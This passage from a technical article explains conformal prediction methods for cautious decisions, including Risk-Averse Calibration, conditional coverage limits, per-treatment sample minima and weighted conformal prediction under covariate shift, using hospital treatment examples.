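| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

In one example, a patient's X-ray is normal with probability 0.6 and shows COVID-19 with probability 0.25, pneumonia with probability 0.1 and lung opacity with probability 0.05. Doing nothing has the highest expected utility, 6.05, followed by more tests at 5.6. At α = 0.1, the hospital could use the set containing normal, COVID-19 and pneumonia, which has probability 0.95. The worst utilities over this set are 0 for doing nothing, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more tests. The max-min rule therefore selects more tests, with a certificate of 4.

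Kiyani and colleagues show that basing a decision on a well-chosen set loses nothing for this goal, even though a set contains much less information than a full list of probabilities. Simeone gives a short proof for a single patient with known probabilities. For a fixed action and any set with probability at least 1 − α, the action's utility is at least its worst value over the set with probability at least 1 − α, so this worst value can't exceed the action's value at risk. The set of all labels under which the action's utility is at least its value at risk has probability at least 1 − α by definition, and the action's worst value over that set is at least the value at risk. An action's value at risk is therefore the highest worst-case utility that any covering set allows. Maximising over both sets and actions gives the action with the highest value at risk.

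The best set depends on the utilities. Conformal methods are often designed to produce the smallest set, but a small set that includes one label with terrible consequences can be less useful than a larger set without that label.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues turn this result into an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, which works with any classifier that outputs a probability for each label.

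1. For each patient x and each coverage level t, compute θ(x,t), the highest utility that some action reaches with probability at least t according to the classifier. Record that action.
2. Choose the patient's coverage level by maximising θ(x,t) + βt. The number β is the same for all patients, and a larger β buys more coverage at the expense of utility.
3. Form the set of labels under which the recorded action achieves at least θ.
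4. For a new patient, try every possible label in turn. Add the patient with that label to the n calibration cases and find the smallest β at which the sets contain at least a fraction 1 − α of the n + 1 labels. Keep the label if the patient's own set contains it at this β.
5. Apply the max-min rule to the labels that remain.

If the calibration cases and the new patient are exchangeable, the final set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, and the certificate holds with the same probability. A poor classifier lowers the certificates but doesn't invalidate them.

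The second step can spread coverage very unevenly. For the patient above, doing nothing gives a utility of 10 with probability 0.6. For coverage above 0.6, the best option is more tests, which guarantee a utility of 4. The algorithm gives this patient full coverage only if 4 + β exceeds 10 + 0.6β, which requires β above 15. Suppose one patient in ten is like this, and each of the other nine is normal with probability 0.99 and otherwise has COVID-19. With a positive β below 15, average coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.951, which exceeds the required 0.9. The hospital then does nothing for patients like the first and issues them a certificate of 10 that fails 40 per cent of the time.

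This is the best solution to the stated problem because it maximises the average certificate, but few hospitals would want it. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to guarantees for predefined groups of patients, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) extends it to guarantees for each chosen action.

The X-ray experiment used 70 per cent of the images in the COVID-19 Radiography Database for training a neural network, 10 per cent for calibration and 20 per cent for testing. One comparison method calibrated the network's probabilities and then chose the action with the highest expected utility. It chose no action for more than 60 per cent of the patients who had COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 reduced this share to below 10 per cent, while average utility fell by less than 5 per cent. Three other methods applied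 the max-min rule to more conventional conformal sets. They also reached their target coverage, but Risk-Averse Calibration gave higher certificates and higher average utility at every α.

The second experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film had a utility of its rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. With α = 0.05, the algorithm recommended 75 per cent fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 than the method that maximised expected utility, but its average utility was 15 per cent lower.

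The loss from being cautious depends heavily on the utilities. In the X-ray table, ordering more tests has a utility of at least 4 whatever the condition, so a cautious choice is never very bad. The researchers built that table with the help of an AI system, and another hospital might value the actions differently. The loss is larger when the safe action, such as withholding a recommendation, earns nothing.

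Kiyani and colleagues fix the coverage and then maximise utility. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people may care more about utility than about coverage, in which case it would make more sense to require a minimum utility and maximise coverage subject to that.

### Full feedback and logged actions

A hospital can work out from a labelled X-ray how every action would have turned out, without having tried any of them. If the label is COVID-19, quarantine would have earned 10, more tests 8, antibiotics 3 and doing nothing 0. Offline reinforcement learning rarely has such feedback. A treatment record contains the patient's health score after the treatment the doctor chose, but not the score another treatment would have led to.

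The same film data could come in either form. In the MovieLens experiment, every test case had a rating, so the researchers knew the reward for both recommending the film and not recommending it. A streaming service that learns a user's opinion only when the user watches a recommended film would have no outcome for many of the films it did not recommend.

Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, write Y(a) for the outcome that would follow action a. Kiyani and colleagues study the special case in which Y(a) is the same for every action. When the outcome depends on the action, the hospital needs a separate set C(s,a) for each treatment. If the utility is the outcome itself and each set contains everything from the lower bound L(s,a) upwards, the worst outcome in the set is L(s,a), and the max-min rule becomes the pessimism rule.

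The mathematics of the rule carries over, but its guarantee doesn't automatically. With a shared label, the certificates of all the actions hold at once whenever the set contains that label. Bounds on separate outcomes need not all hold at once, so 90 per cent coverage for each treatment doesn't ensure 90 per cent coverage for the one that the rule selects. Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage of the outcome under the selected treatment, which they call policy-coupled coverage. They prove that, with this coverage, the max-min rule again has the best worst case, and well-designed sets again do no worse than optimising the certificates directly. They also give a weighted conformal procedure that achieves this coverage. In simulations and a real email-marketing experiment, it achieved higher utility than existing approaches, and treating the data as if one label determined the value of every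 action did worse on both coverage and utility.

The hospital can also calibrate the errors for a treatment only on logged patients who received that treatment. A rarely used treatment therefore has few cases for calibration, and those patients may differ from the ones the hospital is now deciding how to treat. Risk-Averse Calibration, by contrast, can use every labelled X-ray to assess every action.

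### Getting back to the mean

A hospital that wants the highest expected outcome still needs a bound on the mean, and a prediction set alone is a poor basis for one. Hullman and colleagues point out that a set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so someone who maximises expected utility has no single best way to use it. There are several ways to address this, each with its own drawbacks.

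The simplest adds an assumption about the worst possible outcome. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive the highest expected loss that is consistent with a given coverage. In terms of outcomes, if a patient's outcome is at least L with probability 1 − α and never below m, then

mean outcome ≥ (1 − α)·L + α·m.

For the lower bound of 54 from the first example, on a health score that can't fall below 0, this gives 0.9 × 54 = 48.6. But if m is the same for all treatments, the formula changes every bound in the same way and leaves their order unchanged, so the hospital would still prefer the steady treatment to the variable one.

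The formula does change the choice when the worst outcomes differ. The treatment that kills 5 per cent of patients has L = 10 and m = −1,000, so it scores −91. A treatment with L = 3.7 that never harms anyone scores 3.3. The max-min rule would pick the deadly treatment because it uses only outcomes inside the set. Wang and Dobriban report that a conformal method built on their formula made fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule, especially where errors outside the set had serious consequences. But the formula assumes that coverage holds for the individual patient, and conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over patients.

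#### Averaging outcomes in groups

Averaging reduces chance variation. The hospital can shuffle the calibration records of one treatment, divide them into groups of m and use each group's average overestimate as one nonconformity score. The conformal quantile of these scores gives a bound on the *average* outcome of m new patients who receive the treatment. If the new patients are exchangeable with the recorded ones, their average overestimate is exchangeable with the group averages, and the rank argument still applies.

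In the example, averaging over m patients divides the standard deviations by √m. Groups of six are enough to rank the variable treatment first, provided there are many groups. With 10,000 records per treatment in groups of 100, the bounds are about 8.7 for the variable treatment and 4.9 for the other. Larger groups reduce the chance variation but leave fewer scores, and at α = 0.1 the hospital needs at least nine scores. With nine groups of 1,111 patients, the variable treatment's bound is about 9.55, still below the ordinary bound on the mean from the same data, which is 9.87.

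A lower bound L on the average outcome of m new patients is also a bound on the true mean, with less confidence, if group averages are as likely to fall below the true mean as above it. Whenever L exceeds the true mean, at least half of all new group averages fall below L. A new group average falls below L with probability at most α overall, so L exceeds the mean with probability at most 2α. A 90 per cent bound on the group average is therefore at least an 80 per cent bound on the mean. This argument requires roughly symmetric averages, an assumption about the shape of the distribution that conformal prediction otherwise avoids. Averages over large groups usually satisfy it unless rare outcomes are extreme.

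The more serious loss is that the guarantee, though valid for groups, covers only the average patient, while the hospital is choosing a treatment for one patient. Suppose a model overestimates the outcome by 10 points for old patients and underestimates it by 10 for young ones, and each random group contains about as many of both. The errors nearly cancel within each group, so the penalty is small, yet the estimate for an old patient is still 10 points too high. Scores from single patients would have included those errors. Grouping similar patients helps only if the hospital knows which patients are similar, and with two hundred measurements per patient, no two patients match on all of them.

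#### Separating chance from lack of data

Statisticians call chance variation aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty due to lack of data epistemic uncertainty. The hospital could try to estimate the chance variation and subtract it from the total error. Suppose the average squared error on held-out patients is 104, and other evidence puts the variance due to chance at 100. The remaining 4 would be the model's own squared error, so the model is typically off by about 2 points. But if the estimate of the chance variance were 105, the remainder would be negative. To estimate this variance well, the hospital would need repeated outcomes from the same kind of patient under the same treatment, or a noise model it trusts. Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to the total error and doesn't extend to a part that the hospital estimates in some other way.

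Using an uncertainty scale σ that reflects only the lack of data doesn't help, because calibrating on single outcomes adds the chance variation back in. With 10,000 records per treatment, the standard errors of the two averages are 0.1 and 0.01. If the hospital uses these as σ, it divides errors of ordinary size by very small numbers. The scores come out at around 100 and q̂ at about 128, so the penalties are 12.8 and 1.28, the same as before. The hospital can avoid this by setting the multiplier another way, but then the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

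Other methods bound the mean without conformal prediction. Simeone describes one for a finite number of possible results. It starts from the observed frequencies of the results and considers every distribution within a distance

r = √((k·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where k is the number of possible results, n is the number of records and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The distance measures how much probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The lowest mean among these distributions is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − δ. Applied to one treatment for one type of patient, with possible scores of 0, 50 and 100, 1,000 records and δ = 0.1, r is 0.047. In the worst case, 4.7 per cent of the probability moves from 100 to 0, which lowers the mean by 4.7 points. With 100,000 records the penalty is 0.47. The method needs many records of the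 same type of patient, so it can't be applied directly to patients with two hundred measurements each.

Every useful bound on a mean needs some assumption about very low scores, such as a known lowest possible score. Suppose a treatment has a one in 100,000 chance of an outcome worth −10 million. That chance lowers the treatment's mean by 100, yet a dataset of 10,000 records would contain no such case about nine times in ten. The rare outcome hardly changes the tenth percentile, so conformal prediction can bound an outcome without any assumption about the worst case.

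## Coverage where the data is thin

Suppose the doctors gave 90 per cent of the hospital's patients the standard treatment and the rest a rarer one. If a bound holds for 95 per cent of patients on the standard treatment and 45 per cent of those on the rarer one, its marginal coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9, which is all that conformal prediction guarantees at α = 0.1.

A single penalty can easily cover one treatment much better than another. Suppose the model's errors are normally distributed. On the standard treatment they average 0, with a standard deviation of 6 points. On the rare treatment the model overestimates by 11 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A single quantile for all records is then about 9.85, which covers about 95 per cent of patients on the standard treatment but only 45 per cent on the rare one. If the model predicts an outcome of 70 for a patient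 on the standard treatment and 75 on the rare one, subtracting 9.85 from both leaves the rare treatment ahead, although its expected outcome is only 64. Penalties that covered 90 per cent of patients on each treatment would be 7.7 and 23.8. These would give bounds of 62.3 and 51.2, and the hospital would choose the standard treatment.

The penalty is too small for the rare treatment because the calibration set consists mostly of cases that need little caution. The pessimism rule makes this worse because it favours treatments whose bounds are too high.

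In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) measured uneven coverage in a spam filter. He calibrated it on 999 messages for a 5 per cent error rate and tested it on 1,000 others, repeating this with eight random splits. The filter's prediction sets missed the true label for 3.64 per cent of ordinary emails and 9.06 per cent of spam. When Vovk calibrated the two kinds of message separately, the rates became 5.10 and 5.15 per cent. Separate calibration slightly increased the share of messages for which the filter couldn't rule out either label, from 0.41 to 1.15 per cent.

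Rare cases can lose coverage even when they are no harder to predict. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, take a measurement x and an outcome y that are independent and both standard normal, so y has the same distribution at every x. The smallest region that contains 90 per cent of the pairs is a disc of radius 2.15, and its slice at a given x is a prediction interval for y. The interval contains 97 per cent of outcomes at x = 0 but only 56 per cent at x = 2, and it is empty beyond x = 2.15.

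### Why no method can cover every case

The hospital would prefer conditional coverage, a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − α for each state and treatment separately. Without assumptions about the data's distribution, no useful bound can guarantee this when each state consists of two hundred measurements.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof. It can be illustrated with one treatment and a state x so specific that a patient has exactly those measurements with probability zero. The hospital's 1,000 records come from a distribution P. A second distribution P′ equals P except that one patient in a million is in state x and has a score of 0. Under P′, every patient in state x scores 0, so at α = 0.1 the bound for x must be 0 or lower with probability at least 0.9. But 1,000 records from P′ include such a patient with probability below 0.001, and without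 one they have the same distribution as records from P. The bound must therefore also be 0 or lower under P with probability at least 0.899.

Making the special patient rarer brings this probability up to 0.9, and the argument works for any score in place of 0. If scores have no lower limit, the bound at x is therefore minus infinity with probability at least 0.9. This holds even if P is smooth, because the guarantee must hold for every P′ that the data can't rule out. A hospital could satisfy the same guarantee by ignoring its records and randomly setting the bound to minus infinity with probability 0.9 and to plus infinity otherwise.

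The original results concern the length of prediction intervals. Both assume independent draws from a single distribution, which can be any distribution. Vovk allows states from any separable metric space, a very general class that includes spaces of finite lists of numbers. He proves that the interval is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α at almost every state that has probability zero. Lei and Wasserman work with lists of numbers and show that interval lengths are unbounded in every neighbourhood of such a state. A one-sided bound already leaves the upper end open, so infinite length would not make it less informative. The proof above covers one-sided bounds because it concerns individual scores.

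Bounding the mean outcome instead of a single outcome doesn't avoid the problem. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the mean and the median outcome in a given state.

A weaker target would be coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a crude way to reach it. If a bound fails for at most a share αδ of all patients, then even if every failure falls in one group of size δ, the failure rate there is αδ/δ = α. With α and δ both 0.1, the hospital would need 99 per cent marginal coverage. For normal errors centred on 0, this raises the penalty from 1.28 to 2.33 standard deviations. Barber and colleagues prove that, when every exact state has probability zero, no method can produce intervals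 that are essentially shorter on average than this crude solution allows. Covering every group is a severe demand because it includes whichever tenth of patients the bound fails for most often, however little they have in common.

The hospital can still obtain conditional coverage in two ways. If an exact state has positive probability, as when the state is a coarse description such as sex and age group, the hospital will accumulate records of it and can calibrate on those alone. The hospital can also assume, for example, that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the state. Under that assumption, Lei and Wasserman obtain conditional coverage in the limit of large samples by calibrating in ever smaller regions.

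Getting close to the limit can take a very large amount of data. They prove that, for outcome densities that satisfy a basic smoothness condition, the worst-case error in the size of the prediction sets shrinks no faster than (log n / n) to the power 1/(d + 3), where n is the number of data points and d is the number of measurements. With one measurement, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data, ignoring the logarithm. With two hundred, it takes about 2²⁰³ times as much, a number with 62 digits.

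### The minimum sample per treatment

Calibration by group does not assume smoothness. The hospital can calculate a separate quantile for each group, as it did for each treatment earlier, and this works equally well when the groups depend on the patient or on both patient and treatment. Each group has coverage of at least 1 − α, as long as the hospital fixes the groups before looking at the calibration set.

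With n_a records of treatment a, the required rank is ⌈(n_a + 1)(1 − α)⌉. A score of that rank exists only if

(n_a + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n_a, which rearranges to n_a ≥ 1/α − 1.

A group needs at least 9 records to give a finite lower bound at α = 0.1, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01. If it has fewer, the bound is minus infinity and the pessimism rule excludes the treatment. If it has exactly the minimum, the quantile is the largest overestimate in the group, so a single patient determines the whole penalty.

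The hospital can't choose how many records a treatment has. If doctors gave it to one patient in a hundred, a calibration set of 1,000 records contains ten such cases on average, but it contains fewer than nine with probability 0.33. Reaching nine with probability 0.95 takes about 1,440 records. If the hospital also wants separate quantiles for four equally large age groups, it needs at least four times as many records.

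Excluding a treatment is right when the records can't show whether it is harmful. Three good results, for example, don't rule out the possibility that a treatment kills one patient in ten. The loss limit from the first section also still holds, because it compares the chosen treatment with the best one that the records cover properly. But that limit doesn't include the benefit the hospital gives up when the excluded treatment is better than all the others.

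Suppose eight patients received a new drug, the model predicted a score of 80 for each, and they scored between 82 and 91. The standard treatment has a lower bound of 54. At α = 0.1, a finite bound requires nine records, so the drug's bound is minus infinity and the hospital can't pick it. At α = 0.12, eight records are enough, and the bound for a similar patient jumps to 82. This happens with the same data because a ninth patient has a 1/9 (11 per cent) chance of doing worse relative to the prediction than all of the first eight, and 11 per cent lies between the two values of α. A hospital could avoid this jump by reporting the bound of 82 with the 89 per cent coverage that eight records support.

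The margins for simple averages in the first section have no such threshold, because they assume normally distributed noise. If health scores can't fall below 0, the excluded treatment gets a bound of 0 and still comes last. For some rare kind of patient, every treatment may have too little data to meet the threshold. All the bounds are then minus infinity, and the hospital needs another rule, such as doing what the doctors usually did.

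Guaranteeing only average coverage can also stop a method from choosing a rare action, even when that action's outcomes are well known. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* repeated the X-ray experiment at α = 0.05. Risk-Averse Calibration and the other methods in the comparison never chose quarantine. The version with a guarantee for each chosen action chose it for 2.72 per cent of test patients, while the average prediction set grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 of the four possible conditions. The paper also shows that this method's coverage for an action exceeds 1 − α by at most A/((n + 1)p), where A is the number of actions, n is the number of calibration examples and p is the probability of choosing the action. With four actions, 1,000 calibration images and p = 0.0272, this allows an excess of 15 points, so the bound doesn't rule out 100 per cent coverage,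 which would make the method far more cautious than necessary. Even so, the method had an advantage that a hospital with a rare treatment lacks, because it could learn about quarantine from every labelled X-ray.

### How far one calibration set can be off

The 90 per cent guarantee for a treatment is still an average over the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. With independent records and no ties, the true coverage from one particular set follows the distribution

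Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

This is because the share of the population scoring below a randomly drawn score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The bound's true coverage is this share for q̂, the kth smallest score, so it has the same distribution as the kth smallest of n uniform random numbers, which is this Beta distribution. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same result.

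The mean is k/(n + 1). When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At α = 0.1 this gives:

| Records of the treatment | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 23% | 13% |
| 19 | 6.5 points | 20% | 8% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 6% | 0.3% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

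The 13 per cent for nine records is 0.8⁹, the chance that all nine scores lie below the 80th percentile. If twenty treatments have nine records each, the chance that at least one has coverage below 80 per cent is 94 per cent. The affected bounds are too high, so the pessimism rule is more likely to pick those treatments. A stricter α for each treatment would help, but it raises the minimum number of records required.

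*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, by Angelopoulos and Bates, describes 1,000 calibration points as sufficient for most purposes. A hospital that calibrates separately for each treatment would need that many per treatment. Vovk recommends a lower minimum of about 100 records for a typical group.

Instead of coverage that holds only on average over calibration sets, the hospital may want to be 90 per cent sure that its own calibration set gives coverage of at least 1 − α. Even if it uses the largest score, coverage falls short with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, which must therefore be at most 0.1. This raises the minimum number of records from 9 to 22 for α = 0.1, from 19 to 45 for α = 0.05 and from 99 to 230 for α = 0.01. With 99 records and α = 0.1, the hospital would use the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th.

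These results require the records to be independent, not just exchangeable, and apply only to split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction sets no records aside, which makes it attractive when data is scarce, but it guarantees coverage only on average over datasets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* constructs a score for which the fraction of datasets with zero true coverage is close to α in large samples. That score is highly artificial, and ordinary scores may behave well.

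### Pooling similar cases

A hospital with too few records of one treatment can calibrate it together with similar ones. Pooling eleven drugs of the same class with nine records each gives 99 scores and reduces the standard deviation of coverage from 9 percentage points to 3. The guarantee then applies to the pool as a whole, and coverage for a single drug can be lower. By the counting argument of Barber and colleagues, a drug that makes up a share p of the pool has a failure rate of at most α/p. With α = 0.1, a drug that accounts for half of the pool keeps coverage of at least 80 per cent, but for a drug that accounts for one eleventh, α/p exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees no coverage.

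Pooling helps when the drugs' errors are similar. Suppose the pooled quantile covers one of these drugs 85 per cent of the time instead of 90. Pooling has then replaced a random error in coverage of about 9 percentage points with a systematic error of 5 points and a random error of about 3, which is probably an improvement. But collecting more records of every drug would shrink only the random errors, so with 999 records of each drug, separate quantiles would clearly be better.

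*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) uses the data to decide which classes in a classification problem are similar, groups them into clusters, and calibrates each cluster. It guarantees coverage for each cluster, but for individual classes only if the clustering is ideal. Classes that belong to no cluster use the quantile of the whole calibration set. This default is reasonable for prediction but risky for choosing treatments. If the rare treatment from the beginning of this section belonged to no cluster, its penalty would be about 9.85, far below the required 23.8. A pessimistic method should give such a treatment the largest penalty among the plausible clusters, or keep it excluded.

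Barber and colleagues analyse a cautious version of this idea with overlapping groups. For example, a patient may belong to the groups for women, people over 70 and people with diabetes. Their method computes a quantile in every sufficiently large group that contains the patient and uses the largest quantile, so adding groups never makes it less cautious.

The number of groups the data can support depends on the groups' VC dimension, which is the largest number of points they can separate in every possible way. If each group consists of the patients within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is d + 1, where d is the number of measurements per patient, so two hundred measurements give 201. When the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of calibration records, no method that also allows for exchangeable data can do substantially better than the crude solution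 of requiring very high marginal coverage. Here that applies to 99 records or fewer. Barber and colleagues show that their method is efficient when the VC dimension is small compared with δn/log²n, but with δ = 0.1 and 10,000 records that expression is only about 12, far below 201. A hospital with two hundred measurements is therefore better off choosing a few groups by medical judgement.

### Approximate conditional coverage

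Newer methods are designed to tailor prediction sets more closely to the individual patient, but their coverage guarantees are approximate or depend on assumptions. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) sorts existing methods by whether they change the scores or the weights of the calibration points.

Conformalised quantile regression computes the score from a learned quantile, such as the tenth percentile. If that percentile were exactly right in every state, coverage would be 90 per cent in every state. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves an approximate version of this for outcomes under a target policy, provided that the relevant quantile estimates converge to the true values as the data grows. It also warns that this convergence is hard to achieve with data from another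 policy. For an action with no support in the data, the quantile model extrapolates just as the value model does.

Localised conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new one. According to *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026), a randomised version keeps exact marginal coverage and adds a conditional guarantee in a randomised sense. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) bounds coverage at one chosen state, provided that the distribution of outcomes behaves regularly nearby. Both approaches need patients close to the new one, and with two hundred measurements there may be none.

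Another approach, which *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) traces to work including *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, replaces coverage in every state with the condition

E[h(X)·(1{covered} − (1 − α))] = 0

for selected functions h of the patient's features X. Here 1{covered} equals 1 if the bound holds and 0 if it fails. If h is 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else, the condition requires 90 per cent coverage among the over-70s. If h is the constant 1, it requires 90 per cent overall. Adding h = age then means that the patients for whom the bound fails have the same average age as all patients. The bound could still fail mainly for the very young and the very old, as long as their ages balance out. Adding the square of age would rule out most such patterns, but each further function uses up some of the data.

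The Lᵏ approach limits the average of the kth power of the failure rate across states, which penalises concentrated failures. In the opening example, the failure rates are 5 and 55 per cent. Their ordinary average is 10 per cent, but their root mean square (k = 2) is √(0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²) = 0.18. The bound would therefore fail a limit of 0.1 on the root mean square.

The shortage of data also makes it hard to test any of these methods on a rare group. If the hospital has 20 further patients on a treatment and the true coverage is 90 per cent, the observed coverage has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is barely small enough to distinguish 90 per cent coverage from 80.

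More records of a treatment reduce these errors, but the records come from patients whom doctors chose for it. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) distinguishes coverage among the cases where someone took an action from coverage over all cases. Suppose young patients make up 90 per cent of the surgery records, and the bound for surgery holds for 95 per cent of young patients and 45 per cent of old ones, so coverage among the recorded operations is 90 per cent. If half of the hospital's patients are old and it operated on everyone, coverage would be 70 per cent. If it operated only on old patients, coverage would be 45 per cent, unless it first reweighted the records to match the patients it plans to treat.

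## When the new policy acts differently from the data

In the surgery example, coverage falls from 90 to 70 per cent when the hospital starts operating on everyone, because elderly patients' share of operations rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The model overestimates their outcomes more than younger patients', so a new patient's score tends to rank high among the calibration scores and is no longer exchangeable with them.

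Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs (here, the states in which the hospital operates) changes, while the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to restore the guarantee by weighting some calibration records more than others.

### Weighted conformal prediction

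A record's weight is its density ratio, which is the likelihood of its state and action under the target policy divided by their likelihood in the data. A recorded operation has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 if the patient is old and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 if the patient is young.

1. Compute the calibration scores V₁, …, Vₙ as before, with a model trained on other records.
2. Compute the weight wᵢ of each calibration record and the weight w of the new case.
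3. Add up all n + 1 weights to get a total W, and give each score Vᵢ the probability wᵢ/W.
4. Put the remaining probability, w/W, on a score of infinity, because the new case's own score is unknown.
5. Go through the scores in ascending order, adding up their probabilities. The weighted quantile q̂ is the score at which the sum first reaches 1 − α. If the n scores together never reach it, q̂ is infinite.

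With equal weights, every score has probability 1/(n + 1), and the result is the ordinary conformal quantile. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the quantile, so the hospital needs to know only their relative sizes.

The 19 calibration patients in the first section had a largest score of 24 and a second largest of 16, which was q̂ at α = 0.1. Suppose the patients with scores of 7, 13, 16 and 24 are old, and the ratio of old to young patients will be three times as high under the new policy. Old patients then have weight 3 and young ones weight 1. For a new old patient, the total weight is W = 15 + 12 + 3 = 30. The 18 lowest scores have a total probability of 24/30 = 0.8, and adding the largest score brings it to 27/30 = 0.9, so q̂ rises to 24. A prediction of 70 now gives a lower bound of 46 instead of 54. If old patients had a weight above 3, the probability at infinity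 would exceed 0.1 and an old patient's bound would be minus infinity, though a young patient's would still be finite.

To see why this works, suppose someone knows all 20 cases but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one. Here an old patient is three times as likely to be the new case as a young patient, an instance of what Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeability. The new score is therefore a random draw from the 20 scores with probabilities wᵢ/W, so it is at or below their 1 − α quantile under those probabilities with probability at least 1 − α. Moving the unknown score to infinity can only raise the quantile, so the guarantee still holds.

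The coverage is still an average over patients. Suppose the model's errors for surgery are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 6 for young patients, and mean 11 and standard deviation 10 for old ones. With plenty of records, weighting raises the penalty from 9.85 to 19.4. The higher penalty covers the errors for almost all young patients and 80 per cent of old ones.

With less data, the penalty also depends on the patient. If the hospital has 100 recorded operations, 10 of them on old patients, the probability at infinity is 5/105 for a new old patient and 0.56/100.56 for a young one. Typical penalties are about 23 for the old patient and 20 for the young one. If the weights are right, this extra caution grows by construction as patients like the new one become rarer in the records, unlike the penalty from a learned σ. But the change is abrupt, because the penalty can't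 exceed the largest recorded score until it jumps to infinity.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a coverage target of 90 per cent. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2 per cent of test cases from the same distribution, but only 82.2 per cent after the researchers resampled the test set to favour certain inputs. Weighting with the true ratio brought coverage to 90.8 per cent.

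Coverage also varied more from split to split, because a weighted sample gives only as much precision as a smaller unweighted one. A common measure of that smaller size is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is 36 for the 100 recorded operations. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on the original test set and cut the number of calibration points to the effective sample size, coverage varied about as much as it did with weighting. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also describes this variability as a drawback of the correction.

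### The state part and the action part

The density ratio is a product of two ratios:

w(s,a) = [d_target(s) / d_data(s)] × [π_target(a|s) / π_data(a|s)].

Here d(s) is how often state s occurs and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in that state. If the hospital sees the same kinds of patient as before and each needs one decision, the state part is 1. It differs from 1 if the hospital starts to see older patients, or if earlier treatments change patients' condition when they return. Over several visits the action parts can multiply, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) warns that weights over long windows become hard to estimate.

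Suppose the doctors gave a treatment with probability 0.1 to every kind of patient, and 20 of the hospital's 200 calibration records have this treatment. The table shows what happens as the target policy uses the treatment more often.

| Probability under target policy | Weight of records with the treatment | Weight of other records | Effective sample size | Probability at infinity for a patient who gets it |
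|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.89 | 180 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.56 | 72 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 4.8% |

In the last row the target policy always gives the treatment, so only 20 records count and the probability at infinity is 10/210 = 1/21. With 80 records instead of 200, about 8 would count, which is below the minimum of nine records per treatment. The probability at infinity would then be 1/9, which is above α = 0.1, so the bound would be infinite.

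Doubling the use of the treatment loses hardly any data, but the bound in the second row is of limited use to a pessimistic hospital because it holds only on average over both groups. To compare treatments, the hospital has to consider what would happen for each one if it always gave that treatment, which is the case in the last row. Weighting adds no information about a treatment that doctors rarely used.

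Weighting corrects for which patients received the treatment. Suppose there are equally many young and old patients, and the doctors operated on 45 per cent of the young and 5 per cent of the old. The weights for a policy that operates on everyone are then 1/0.45 = 2.2 for young patients and 1/0.05 = 20 for old ones, a ratio of 9. Correcting the age mix directly gives the same ratio. Young patients are 90 per cent of those who had surgery but half of all patients, so their weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the weight for old patients is 0.5/0.1 = 5. A separate quantile for surgery without these weights would count young patients too heavily.

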